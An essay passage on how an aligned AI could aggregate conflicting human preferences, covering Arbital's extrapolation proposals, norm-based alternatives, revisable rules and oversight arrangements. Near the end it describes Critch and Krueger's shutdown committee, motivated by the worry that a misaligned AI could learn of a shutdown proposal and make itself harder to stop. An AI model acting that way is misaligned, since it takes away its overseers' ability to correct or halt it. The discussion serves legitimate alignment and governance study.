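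Arbital also discusses a parliamentary model, in which people can spend their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. A small minority that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could then prevent it. But Yudkowsky added a warning in 2023, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg, about one version of this model. In that version, random dictatorship decides everything if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If one of them is chosen, the outcome is worth −100 to everyone else, and otherwise it is worth 1. The others can therefore expect

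$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

if the talks fail. They would do slightly better to let the malicious 1 percent have all the world's resources in return for an outcome worth 0. Yudkowsky considers this reason enough to reject that starting point.

A majority could also hold malicious or callous preferences. Arbital considers a future in which 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the contributors would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the contributors a veto over everyone else.

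The starting weights are also open to dispute. Arbital's proposal counts all living humans equally and lets them decide whether to give weight to animals or the dead. A commenter on the page lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their current influence or including everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. The commenter also asks why, if the purpose is to avoid conflict, each person shouldn't get just enough influence to have no reason to defect. That would favour researchers, investors and regulators.

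Extrapolation could still help a great deal if most disagreements come from mistakes like Fred's, but nobody knows how many do. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final rules. Arbital also says the proposal is too difficult for a first attempt at very capable AI, and recommends starting with a system with a limited task. A small group would then choose a task that could affect everyone, before any procedure for consulting everyone was in use.

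### Are preferences the wrong input?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the discussion shouldn't start from preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI should treat preferences as evidence of what matters, not as the thing to satisfy. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. That answer measures enjoyment but doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories, and the copyright holders may deserve a veto.

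Preferences can also be poor guides to what is good for the people who hold them. Better information can in principle correct a mistaken preference, but it doesn't help with *adaptive* preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available, sometimes under oppressive or addictive conditions. It also doesn't help when someone's values change, because neither the old values nor the new ones have to be based on a mistake. An AI that serves whatever people currently prefer may also have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

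Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's values without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. That refusal deals with many malicious requests without weighing the malice against anything else. They point out that labelers often already judge responses by a standard, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than by what they personally want.

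Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply this to the two most common targets for alignment, which are following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both targets give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't adequately address the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. They would align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

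These views mostly move the aggregation problem elsewhere. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) acknowledges that rules for weighing different parties' claims raise the question of who sets the rules, and answers with fair social deliberation. But deliberation also needs rules for who takes part, what they discuss and how it ends. The talk abstract *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues, following the philosopher John Broome, that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same kidney and the first has twice as strong a claim, this suggests a lottery that gives the first patient a two-thirds chance, but someone still has to judge how strong each claim is.

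Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to the worry that negotiations might fail in several ways. When a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. An AI could also follow the norms that people *would* agree on, although working those out is another form of extrapolation and has the same difficulty with disagreement. They concede that failure is more dangerous when systems can seriously harm others, but expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

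That last point seems right, and social choice theory helps explain why. A norm for one role can sometimes be a single number, such as a speed limit. Preferences over that number may well be single-peaked, in which case the group can choose the median preferred value without creating cycles or rewarding lies. Dividing a large decision into many small norms can therefore make aggregation easier. But settling each part separately can leave everyone worse off, as in the example of the three families and their bus stops.

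Even a fair process would not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) traces misalignment to objectives and information as well as to the choice of principals. People could agree on a principle and still get a system that pursues a different objective or lacks the information to apply the principle.

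### A perfect rule, a good enough rule or a revisable one

A requirement to find a perfect aggregation rule first could never be met, because the impossibility theorems show that no rule can have every attractive property at once. People aren't close to moral agreement either. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, conclude that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to justify or legitimise an AI's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

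LaCroix suggests asking instead whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A good enough rule would reliably avoid outcomes that almost everyone considers terrible, and would not ruin any group. Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* describes a similar proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit. An AI would follow society's preferences where there is broad agreement, such as on avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where there isn't. Reddy objects that rights can conflict with unanimity, as Sen proved. That is a drawback, but a society can survive occasional disputes like the one between Prude and Lewd.

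Being able to revise a rule can be worth more than starting with a better one. Suppose one rule wastes 10 percent of the possible benefit each year, and people replace it with a perfect one after two years. Another wastes only 1 percent a year, but nobody can change it. After 20 years the second rule has wasted as much as the first, and its losses keep growing. This comparison assumes the damage stops when the rule changes. It doesn't apply to deaths or a permanent seizure of power, so a revisable rule must also be good enough to prevent those.

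Regular votes on the rule don't guarantee that people can revise it in practice. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer X to Y, the system gives everyone X, and each year a tenth of those who still object get used to it. After ten years, only 17 percent object. If the system had picked Y, only 18 percent would object. A survey would find more than 80 percent support for whichever option the system had picked, so it would be poor evidence that the original choice was right.

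The procedure for changing the aggregation rule matters too. Yudkowsky proposed that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out, but he worried that the same caution would make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design. He wrote that "initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps". But if a bare majority can change any rule, it can also abolish future votes. One way to reconcile the two concerns is to make it easy to stop the system, moderately hard to change its rule, and very hard to remove people's power to do either.

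Critch and Krueger suggest giving every member of a diverse oversight committee the authority to start a shutdown. They also want the committee to be able to meet without the AI finding out what it discussed. Otherwise, a member who suspects the AI is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the AI could find out and make itself harder to stop. A single member could abuse the shutdown authority to block useful work, and a society that depends on the AI for electricity or medicine might not be able to switch it off safely.

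People don't need to share values to agree on arrangements like these. Critch and Krueger compare them to company bylaws, which directors accept before they know what they will disagree about. Bylaws also include terms for leaving, but nobody can leave a society whose shared decisions an AI makes. Its members would therefore have more reason to settle beforehand who can stop the system, who can change its rule and how large a majority that takes.
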